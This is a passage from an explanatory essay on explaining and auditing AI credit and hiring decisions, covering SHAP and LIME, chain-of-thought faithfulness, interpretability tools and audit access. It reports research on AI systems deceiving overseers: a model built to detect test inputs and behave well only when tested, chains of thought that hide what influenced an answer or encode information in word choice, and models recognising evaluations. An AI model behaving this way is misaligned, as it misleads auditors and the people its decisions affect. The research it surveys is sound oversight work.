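A decision usually has several true counterfactuals, though, and somebody has to choose between them. The woman who scored 49 on the twelve-line table could qualify by cutting her debt payments, but she could also reach 54 by saving a month's income, or 61 by waiting until her missed payment was more than two years old. A counterfactual also assumes that nothing else changes. If savings also affected the score, an applicant who used his savings to repay £4,000 might be refused again.

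### Who the applicant is compared with

SHAP uses a comparison group to fill in facts about the applicant that are treated as unknown, and changing the group can change the main reason given for a score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives an example from simulated credit records, using two comparison groups to explain the same model's score for the same applicant. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. The delinquency contributed most to the applicant's worse score when the group was a broad sample of people who narrowly passed. Credit use contributed most when the group was people who narrowly passed despite similar delinquencies and who used 27% of their available credit on average.

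*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed for choosing which reasons to give rejected applicants. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, uses Shapley's rule to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among them, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues think the reference should be close to the approval line, because applicants want to know where they fell short of approval, not how they differ from an excellent customer. The bank's researchers allowed for this, but their illustration used a more favourable profile.

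Even with a good reference, the procedure can leave out the most useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Shapley's rule splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If that figure is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

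Ranking factors by how much each one alone would change the score can also fail. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, and this applicant has both. Fixing only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear among the reasons, even though they caused the penalty.

### A biased model that looked fair

These problems arise even when everyone is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest supplier could also make a model behave well whenever somebody seems to be testing it. The altered applications used in these tests often look unlike real ones. For example, noise might produce a 22-year-old whose oldest account is 30 years old. The supplier can therefore train a detector to recognise altered applications.

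One experiment used records of 1,000 German loan applicants and three models. The first scored applicants only by gender, and the second, a harmless one, used only loan payments as a share of income. The third, a detector, learned to tell real applications from altered ones. The combined system sent real applications to the sexist model and altered ones to the harmless model.

For 91% of the applicants held back for testing, LIME ranked the harmless input as the main reason for the decision. A version built to fool SHAP moved the main reason away from gender in 85% of cases. The version aimed at LIME still made the same decisions about real applicants as the sexist model, but the one aimed at SHAP matched it only 80% of the time because the detector sometimes misclassified real applicants as altered ones.

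A lender that compared refusal rates for men and women would have detected the bias immediately, since the model was still just as sexist with real applicants. The result is more worrying for a lender that relies on explanations alone to check a score it has bought. Using both methods offers some protection, because Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against attacks on either method. But models that weren't built to deceive can also give strange scores to impossible applications, because the training data contains no such cases, and those scores still affect the explanation.

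### Different methods, different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 21 had seen the methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour.

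Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of model. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, which has twenty inputs. In a separate survey, the researchers showed data scientists and researchers conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

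Some of these disagreements are harmless, because the methods measure different things. If an applicant's debts are exactly average, LIME may show that risk rises steeply with debt while SHAP gives debt no points, and both can be right. Shanklin and colleagues argue that even requiring an explanation to be "faithful" leaves several choices open, so a business should choose a method based on what the explanation is for. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more often. The lender would then have fewer conflicting explanations to deal with, but the methods could still agree on the wrong reason.

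A single method can also give different explanations after a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. These inputs overlap so much that equally good models can rely mainly on either. If the lender retrains the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP may rank income first in about half the versions and the ratio first in the rest.

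Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such overlapping inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two inputs can't be separated. This makes the ranking stable, but the average describes all of those models, and the lender used only one of them to refuse the applicant. The average would explain the decision better if the lender also based its decisions on the models' average prediction. Grouping income and the debt ratio into one factor, as the Wells Fargo procedure could, would take less computation but give the applicant a vaguer reason.

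### What attributions cannot establish

A positive attribution for debt does not guarantee that less debt would help the applicant, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP and any other method that is both complete and linear. Complete here means that the attributions add up to the gap between the model's prediction and its average prediction. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect.

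Suppose a scoring model's only input is debt, its average prediction is 6%, and it predicts 10% for an applicant who owes £10,000. An explanation that divides the difference among the inputs must attribute all 4 percentage points to debt. That figure depends only on the applicant's prediction and the average, so it doesn't show whether the prediction would rise or fall if the applicant's debt changed.

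Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a sufficiently flexible class of models, any attribution can accompany any model behaviour near the applicant. So someone who knows only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether to raise or lower an input. The theorem concerns what an attribution guarantees across the whole class, not how often SHAP misleads people about the models businesses train. It doesn't apply to linear models, where every common method gets the direction right. It also matters less if the lender has constrained its trees so that more debt never lowers the estimated risk, although the lender then knows the direction without SHAP.

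To see whether the problem occurs in practice, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They raised and lowered each input, recorded how the network's output changed, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the change. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but also failed in many cases.

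Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times to answer it. With ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That guarantee assumes the output changes gradually, whereas trees' output changes in jumps. But the lender's 600 trees, with eight endings each, contain only 4,200 yes-or-no questions. If the lender varies debt alone, the output can change only at the debt thresholds in those questions. The lender can therefore get an exact answer, without LIME or SHAP, by running the model once between each pair of neighbouring thresholds.

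### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, are more optimistic about these methods. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For each input, they sorted cases by value into about twenty bands and averaged the SHAP values in each band to get a curve. They then predicted new cases by adding up the heights of the curves, fitting only an overall level.

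Selbæk and Hammer tested this on 13 datasets with four types of black box. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, compared with 54% for curves built from LIME. They also used AUC to measure how well each predictor separated the real outcomes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box, average of four types | 0.917 |
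| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME curves | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results favour an accurate black box with explanations over Rudin's alternative, a readable model. On their reading, a business keeps the black box's extra accuracy and loses little of what the additive model would have shown. They add that the scores can't settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions.

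The accuracy gap may not carry over to lending. None of the 13 datasets concerns loans, and the researchers excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, which made it a poor test of curves. Careful preparation of the FICO data eliminated the black box's lead.

A bigger problem with Selbæk and Hammer's reading is that additive curves can't show interactions, which are probably where most of the black box's advantage over the additive model comes from. The explanations therefore cover roughly what a readable model could have supplied and leave out what the business chose the black box for. Selbæk and Hammer partly concede this when they write that explaining a complex model with additive curves loses the same information as fitting an additive model in the first place.

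A high average match between an explanation and a model can also hide false reasons in individual cases. Suppose SHAP curves reproduce the trees' decisions for 19,600 of 20,000 applicants, or 98%. The trees refuse the other 400 because these applicants have both a short credit history and heavy use of credit. Each factor looks nearly harmless on its own curve, since most people who have one don't have the other. If the lender takes its reasons from the curves, it may tell all 400 that they were refused for a late payment, although the trees would have refused them even without one.

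A lender would more likely use SHAP values calculated for each applicant, which this study doesn't test directly. These values always add up to the model's exact prediction, but invented values can add up to it too. In the earlier example, 11 points for income and 1 for debt also make 12. Selbæk and Hammer warn against tests that use only these totals, because fabricated explanations would pass them.

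Software that grades explanations can mislead a lender too. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether six quality measures scored the intact versions better. The best existing measure did so 98% of the time, and their own did so 97% of the time. Two measures that give higher marks to explanations concentrated on a few inputs scored the damaged version better about two-thirds of the time.

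The curves are more useful for finding faults like the asthma rule, even if they describe some individual decisions badly. Before giving an applicant a reason, though, the lender should test it on that applicant's file. With twelve factors, the lender can replace each factor, and each pair of factors, with values typical of people who narrowly passed. These 78 runs of the model would catch the misreported credit-use figure that Shapley's rule left out, as well as a penalty that disappears only when the applicant fixes two problems at once.

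## When a language model gives its reasons

A scoring model gives no reasons, so a lender has to get them from a separate method such as LIME or SHAP, whereas a language model can write its own. Suppose a language model reads a loan applicant's bank statements and the note she sent with them, then recommends refusing her and writes that her income varies too much from month to month. That reason is clear and relevant, and would probably satisfy a loan officer. But the model might have recommended the loan if she had written the note in more formal English.

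### Good reasons and true ones

A language model produces reasons the same way it produces any other text. It turns the words so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment. It adds one fragment to the text and repeats the process. The activations that lead to "refuse" may reflect an applicant's income, name and spelling together. When the model then explains the refusal, it writes what plausibly comes next, which is likely to be about income and debt because people usually cite those when they explain refusals. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that training does not tie the text of an explanation to the computation that produced the answer.

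An explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, because the model generates each new word from all the text so far, including its own. But that text also includes the applicant's name, which can affect both the chain of thought and the answer.

A good justification gives reasons that would support the decision, but it need not be faithful. "Her income is irregular" could be a good justification for refusing a loan even if the applicant's income made no difference to the decision. A faithful explanation might also be a terrible justification, such as "her name sounds foreign". A loan officer who finds an explanation convincing has learned only that it is a good justification. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites research in which people found models'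 explanations very convincing, but how convincing they found them did not correlate with how well the explanations helped them predict what the model would do.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something in the input that shouldn't matter. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The model's score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint.

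The usual baseline is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In that study, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a lender shouldn't assume that a long explanation is complete.

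Young ran the same kind of test on twelve models whose weights anyone can download, and their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found that about 87.5% of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. A lender that saw only the final answers would have missed most of these acknowledgements. The scores are also rough, because the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little.

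Tests that use hints can't catch every kind of unfaithful reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two kinds they miss. A model may need to write something to reach its answer even though the words don't reflect the computation. Researchers test for this by altering the chain of thought and checking whether the model does worse. A model may also hide information in its choice of words, which researchers test for by paraphrasing the chain of thought and making the same check.

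*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 leading models on sentiment and school mathematics tasks. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, relied more on their written reasoning. An unnecessary sentence may still be true, though. A loan officer with five good reasons to refuse a loan would still refuse with only four.

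A model's stated reasons can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. A lender could ask whether Ann's bank statements show a steadier income than Bob's, then ask separately whether Bob's show a steadier income than Ann's. If the model answers yes both times and argues well for each, something other than the bank statements is affecting its answers.

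### The case for the model's own explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the next. They showed a second model the first model's answer to one case and asked it to predict the answer to a similar case, with and without the first model's explanation. They then calculated

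(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as health and employment, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

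But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved.

These results are compatible with the poor scores on hints. If debt decides most of a lender's cases, an explanation that names debt will predict most of them, even if it omits a smaller effect of the applicant's religion. The lender can use the explanations to get a rough idea of what the model does, but not to rule out discrimination.

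### Where the newest models stand

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought reveal less about its behaviour than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mostly because Astra's are shorter and sometimes almost empty. In some tests, even its longer chains of thought were less revealing. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers mentioned such influences more often than Sol's, so the gap that Young found between reasoning and answers doesn't hold for every model.

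OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Deciding whether to approve a loan is a fairly easy task, and if a model can do it without writing any reasoning, the reasoning it does write may leave out some of what influenced the decision.

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three companies had published a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though its more powerful models are improving. Google DeepMind calls the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon legible and informative, but harder to monitor than that of past models. The companies use different tests, so a lender can't use their figures to choose the most faithful model.

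### An experiment in hiring

The clearest business example is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), in which eight language models decided which job candidates to interview. Four were commercial (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet) and four had downloadable weights (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3).

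The main tests used 111 real résumés from people in information technology, with only the names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or White candidate and a man or woman. Any consistent gap in interview rates therefore had to come from those changes. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination, one of which explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as harming them.

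With a simple prompt, the instructions nearly eliminated the gaps. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and text from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The gaps came back, always in favour of Black candidates and women. Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and the largest gap for any model was 12 points. With text from Meta's careers page, the commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when they also had to be selective. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page was the cause, but deleting it made little difference.

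Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review it. They also found none when they looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed when the candidate's name or pronouns were changed.

In one of their examples, the model assessed the same résumé under two names. It described an electrical engineer with about 20 years of experience, mostly military. For Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the experience was government-focused but that "the core IT skills are transferable", and recommended an interview. For Todd Baker, it counted the military background and lack of modern technology experience against him and recommended rejection. Either assessment would look reasonable to a manager who hadn't seen the other.

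### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. They ran each model on made-up scenarios that differed in race or gender and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction *u*, which separates (for example) activations for Black and White names. They also found the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation *v* with

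v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction. If the two groups average 5 and 1, the midpoint is 3, and the edit sets this position to 3 for every candidate. It doesn't change the parts of the activation at right angles to that direction.

The edit typically reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked on résumés that had no name but mentioned an alumni group at Morehouse College, which has mostly Black students, or at Emory University, which doesn't. Removing names wouldn't have fixed the gaps in those cases. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower on a test of general knowledge.

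The edit also changed the overall share of candidates accepted. In a realistic setting, the smaller Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But raising one group to the other's rate would increase the average by only half the gap, or 6 points for a gap of 12, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. An employer would have to check for such changes before calling the edit a targeted correction.

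It would also need access to the model's activations, which is why Karvonen and Marks tried the edit only on the four downloadable models. A lender that rents a commercial model through its supplier's interface can't make this edit itself.

### The same problem in lending

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for unstated influences and applied it to loans as well as hiring. One language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might matter. Software then writes two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less, and submits both to the model being tested. If the factor doesn't matter, the decision should flip about equally often in each direction. The researchers called an influence unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

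They tested seven models on up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications:

| What raised the approval rate | Models with this unstated influence | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| A more formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

In one pair of applications, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The debts and income were identical, but the model wrote in one response that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern and in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where religion had changed the decision.

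Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts much more often, sometimes to call them irrelevant to the loan. That doesn't prove they had no effect on its decision. To find out, a lender would have to change those facts and run the application again.

An employer also can't assume that the bias will always favour the same group. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. The models answered only yes or no and saw little about the employer, so those that looked fair might not be fair with a real company's prompt. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, used nameless résumés from Singapore and found that 18 models tended to favour languages,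 hobbies and other details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

### What tools can find inside a model

To make their edit, Karvonen and Marks had to find race and gender in the model's activations. Researchers have several ways to look for concepts like these, and all of them require access to the activations.

A probe is a simple formula used to detect one fact from a model's activations. A lender could collect 2,000 applications, half of which mention the applicant's religion, record the activations as the model reads each one, and fit the formula's weights to distinguish the two halves. If the formula then works on new applications, the activations contain information about religion.

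The model's activations could contain information about an applicant's religion without the model using it, just as a loan officer can know an applicant's religion and ignore it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a study in which probes picked up information that models didn't use, and another in which probes for grammar failed on new kinds of text. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a probe can read from what drives a model's behaviour. To find out whether the model uses religion, the lender has to alter the activations and see whether the model's decisions change.

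A probe also finds only what somebody has trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations, can turn up patterns that nobody asked for. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation as

v ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ are zero. Researchers look at the texts that make a pattern active and give it a name. They have found patterns, or features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, for emotional states and for behaviour that matters for safety. The lender might see that features for late rent and informal writing were active when the model read an application.

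The sum is approximate, so it can leave out something that mattered. The features' names are guesses, often made by another language model. Researchers grade these guesses automatically, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in the grades to choices about how to set up the process. A lender shouldn't assume that a feature labelled "informal writing" responds only to informal writing.

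Tracing estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer. For a loan decision, the answer can be measured as the model's internal score for "approve" minus its score for "refuse". A feature's effect is roughly its amount multiplied by how fast this difference changes as the amount grows. For example, a difference of −0.4 means the model refuses. If the informal-writing feature has an amount of 3, and each unit lowers the difference by 0.2, removing the feature should raise the difference by 0.6, to 0.2, and change the decision to an approval. The estimate assumes a straight-line effect, so the lender should check it by removing the feature and running the model again.

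Karvonen and Marks tried tracing on their hiring models. Features related to race and gender seemed more prominent in the models that later proved more biased. When models reasoned before answering, tracing from later layers also revealed demographic features that were absent from the written reasoning. But the researchers had few models and many choices about how to analyse them. They also got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail. They treat the findings as a lead for further research.

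A newer tool translates activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training Claude to do this for its own activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Loan officers would find sentences much easier to use than lists of features. But a language model writes these sentences too, so the lender would have to test them like any other explanation.

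None of these tools can yet give the lender a complete list of what influenced one decision. They are more useful for suggesting what to test.

### Questioning a model as one would a person

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, who works on mathematical genomics, think businesses can often trust AI without inspecting its internal workings. In an article for Warwick Business School, they note, as Lipton did, that people are opaque too and that the reasons people give may not be the real ones. We still trust people after asking for their reasons, challenging their answers and checking whether those answers stay consistent. Chater and Myers want businesses to do the same with AI for as long as they use it. They accept that a coherent system may still be deceptive, and that studying its internal workings matters for safety and debugging.

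Their proposal combines two kinds of test that give different evidence. The lender can ask the model, "Would you have approved her if she belonged to another religion?", but the answer is more text of the kind the lender was trying to check. Changing the religion in her file and resubmitting it produces an actual decision. Karvonen and Marks found the bias in hiring by changing the résumés. If they had only asked Claude to defend its rejection of Todd Baker, it would probably have written a coherent defence.

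Unlike a loan officer, a model can judge both versions of a file afresh, and it can do this for thousands of files. The lender will need many pairs of applications, because a gap of 3.7 percentage points would produce a net difference of about four decisions in 100 pairs, which could easily be chance.

How the question is asked also matters. Asking for reasons sometimes removed the bias in the hiring experiment, but Tan and colleagues found that doing so may amplify bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that making models choose between two résumés can create a false gap between groups, because the models respond to format and to which résumé comes first. In its tests, effects of this kind made one group appear to be selected only 39% as often as another. A lender should therefore test the model with the same prompts it uses in its daily work, and vary the order of anything it asks the model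 to compare.

These tests find only the influences that somebody thinks to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their software will miss any factor that the language model doesn't suggest. This is a good reason to look inside the lender's model as well. If tracing suggests that informal writing contributed to refusals, the lender can rewrite a few hundred notes in a formal tone and count how many refusals become approvals.

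A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research evaluated Astra for OpenAI and, in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting, found signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised an evaluation. The lender can make its own tests harder to recognise by using real applications with one detail changed in each.

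## Audits: what an outsider can establish, and what secrecy blocks

The lender can run all of these tests itself, but applicants, regulators and courts have little reason to trust its results. They may want an audit, a check against a stated standard by someone independent of the firms that built and use the system. An auditor can check a claim such as "Among applicants with similar incomes and debts, approval rates for people under and over 25 differ by less than two percentage points," but "The model treats people fairly" is too vague to check.

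### Three levels of access

What an auditor can establish depends on the access that the lender and its suppliers allow. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe three main kinds. Black-box access lets auditors only submit inputs and look at outputs. White-box access lets them examine and alter the model's internal numbers. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as its training data, source code, design documents and the developer's test results.

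For the lender's 600 trees, each kind answers different questions:

| What the auditor gets | A question this can answer | A question this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Does this applicant's score change if only her age changes? | Is there any applicant whose score depends on age? |
| The model's insides | Does any tree use postcodes? | Why did training make postcodes matter? |
| Surrounding documents and data | Did the lender train the model on loans that officers had hand-picked? | What score will the model give a new applicant? |

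Suppose the standard forbids the model to use postcodes. An auditor who can only query the model could change the postcode on 10,000 applications and find that every score stays the same. But the trees might use postcodes only for self-employed people who want large loans, and the sample might contain none. An auditor who has the model can search all 4,200 of its yes-or-no questions and get a definite answer in seconds. To find out whether house value is standing in for postcode, the auditor would also want the training data.

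A language model has no such list of questions to search. White-box access still helps, because auditors can calculate which changes to an input would shift the output most instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model a little to check for harmful abilities it doesn't normally show, and use the tools for finding concepts in its activations.

Casper and colleagues warn that queries alone can mislead. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always verify a system's performance better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google has a point if "performance"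 means how often the model is right, since nobody can work out an error rate by reading source code, but it is wrong about the postcodes.

Developers also worry that auditors will leak their models. One answer is to let auditors run any calculation they like on a model without letting them copy it. In early 2024, though, outside auditors of the leading AI models could mostly just query them and read some summary documents. Casper and colleagues want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. That seems the least a reader needs, because a finding of no problems means much less after a thousand queries than after a month with the model and its training data.

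### What a selection rate can show

Suppose the lender is hiring loan officers and uses software to choose whom to interview. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the software selects 300 of the men and 210 of the women. An auditor can compare the groups by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one:

(210 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (300 ÷ 1,000) = 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

This number is called the impact ratio. Under a common benchmark in US employment practice, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that this benchmark isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and that the federal agency that uses it calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

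With a thousand applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap this large. (With ten in each, three men and two women would give a ratio of 0.67 and mean nothing.) So the auditor has found a real disparity, but not what caused it. The applicants might have been applying for two different jobs:

| Job | Men: applied, selected | Women: applied, selected | Selection rate for each sex |
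|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 600, 252 | 300, 126 | 42% |
| Personal loans | 400, 48 | 700, 84 | 12% |
| Both | 1,000, 300 | 1,000, 210 | 30% for men, 21% for women |

Within each job, the software selects men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because more women applied for the job that was harder to get. But the same totals could come from a single job for which the software marks people down for career breaks, and the auditor couldn't tell these cases apart from the totals alone.

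Even an auditor who knows why the software selects fewer women may not know whether the reason is justified. If the software favours people with a lending qualification that fewer women have, someone who understands the work has to judge whether loan officers need it. Similar selection rates for men and women are also weak evidence of fairness, because the software could select equal shares of each while picking the best men and choosing women at random.

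### Reconstructing one decision

An applicant who disputes a refusal needs an auditor to reconstruct that single decision. This can be difficult because, according to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people. Companies often record what they send to an AI service and what it returns, but leave out much of what shaped the result.

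Suppose the lender's agent prepared a file in March, the lender refused the applicant, and she complains in September. The log would need to contain at least the following:

| What the log should contain | What an auditor could not otherwise rule out |
|---|---|
| The inputs, exactly as they arrived | Somebody has since corrected her income, hiding the original mistake |
| The model's version and settings | The supplier has changed the model since March |
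| The instructions to the model | Staff had told it to treat freelance income as unsteady |
| The documents it retrieved | It read last year's lending policy |
| Its tool calls and their results | It fetched the credit file of someone with the same name |
| Any human edits, with names and times | An officer overruled a recommendation to approve her |

If the decision came from the 600 trees, the auditor can run the same version on the same inputs and get 6.1% again. A language model may give a different answer, because software usually picks each fragment of its text at random, according to probabilities the model calculates. If the model would recommend refusing this applicant 30% of the time and approving her 70%, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

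The lender can set the software to always pick the most likely fragment, but that doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the total can depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order can vary with how many other requests the server is handling. When two fragments are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may change.

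The log therefore has to keep the model's original output as well as its inputs. Replaying the case is still useful because it shows how consistently the model makes the same recommendation. If the model recommends refusal in only 60 of an auditor's 200 runs, an applicant who was refused was probably unlucky. That may give her a better ground for complaint than anything in the model's stated reasons.

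### Proving that a rule was followed without publishing it

The lender writes its own log, so an applicant may wonder whether the lender rewrote it, or changed the points table after seeing who had applied. Publishing the table in advance would reassure her, but the lender may want to keep it secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) suggests using cryptography to reassure her without publishing the table.

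The lender first makes a commitment, which is like sealing the table in an envelope. It combines the table with a long random number, uses a standard formula to turn them into a short code, and publishes that code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the table, and the random number stops people from guessing tables and checking whether the code matches. The lender cannot swap tables later either, because changing a missed payment from 8 points to 7, for example, would mean the code no longer matched.

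The lender then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the proof would show that the committed table, applied to this woman's application, leads to a refusal. She can check the proof without seeing the table. An auditor could check such proofs for every applicant to establish that the lender applied the same table to everyone.

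The proof establishes only that the lender followed its rule. A lender that deducted 25 points from women's scores could prove just as easily that it had done so consistently. A lender whose table doesn't use sex could prove that too, but someone has to think to ask for it. The proof takes the inputs as given, so it won't reveal that a clerk typed the wrong income. The method suits a short table much better than a language model, because a model would require vastly more calculation and the lender would also have to commit to how it makes the random choices.

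### New York City's hiring law

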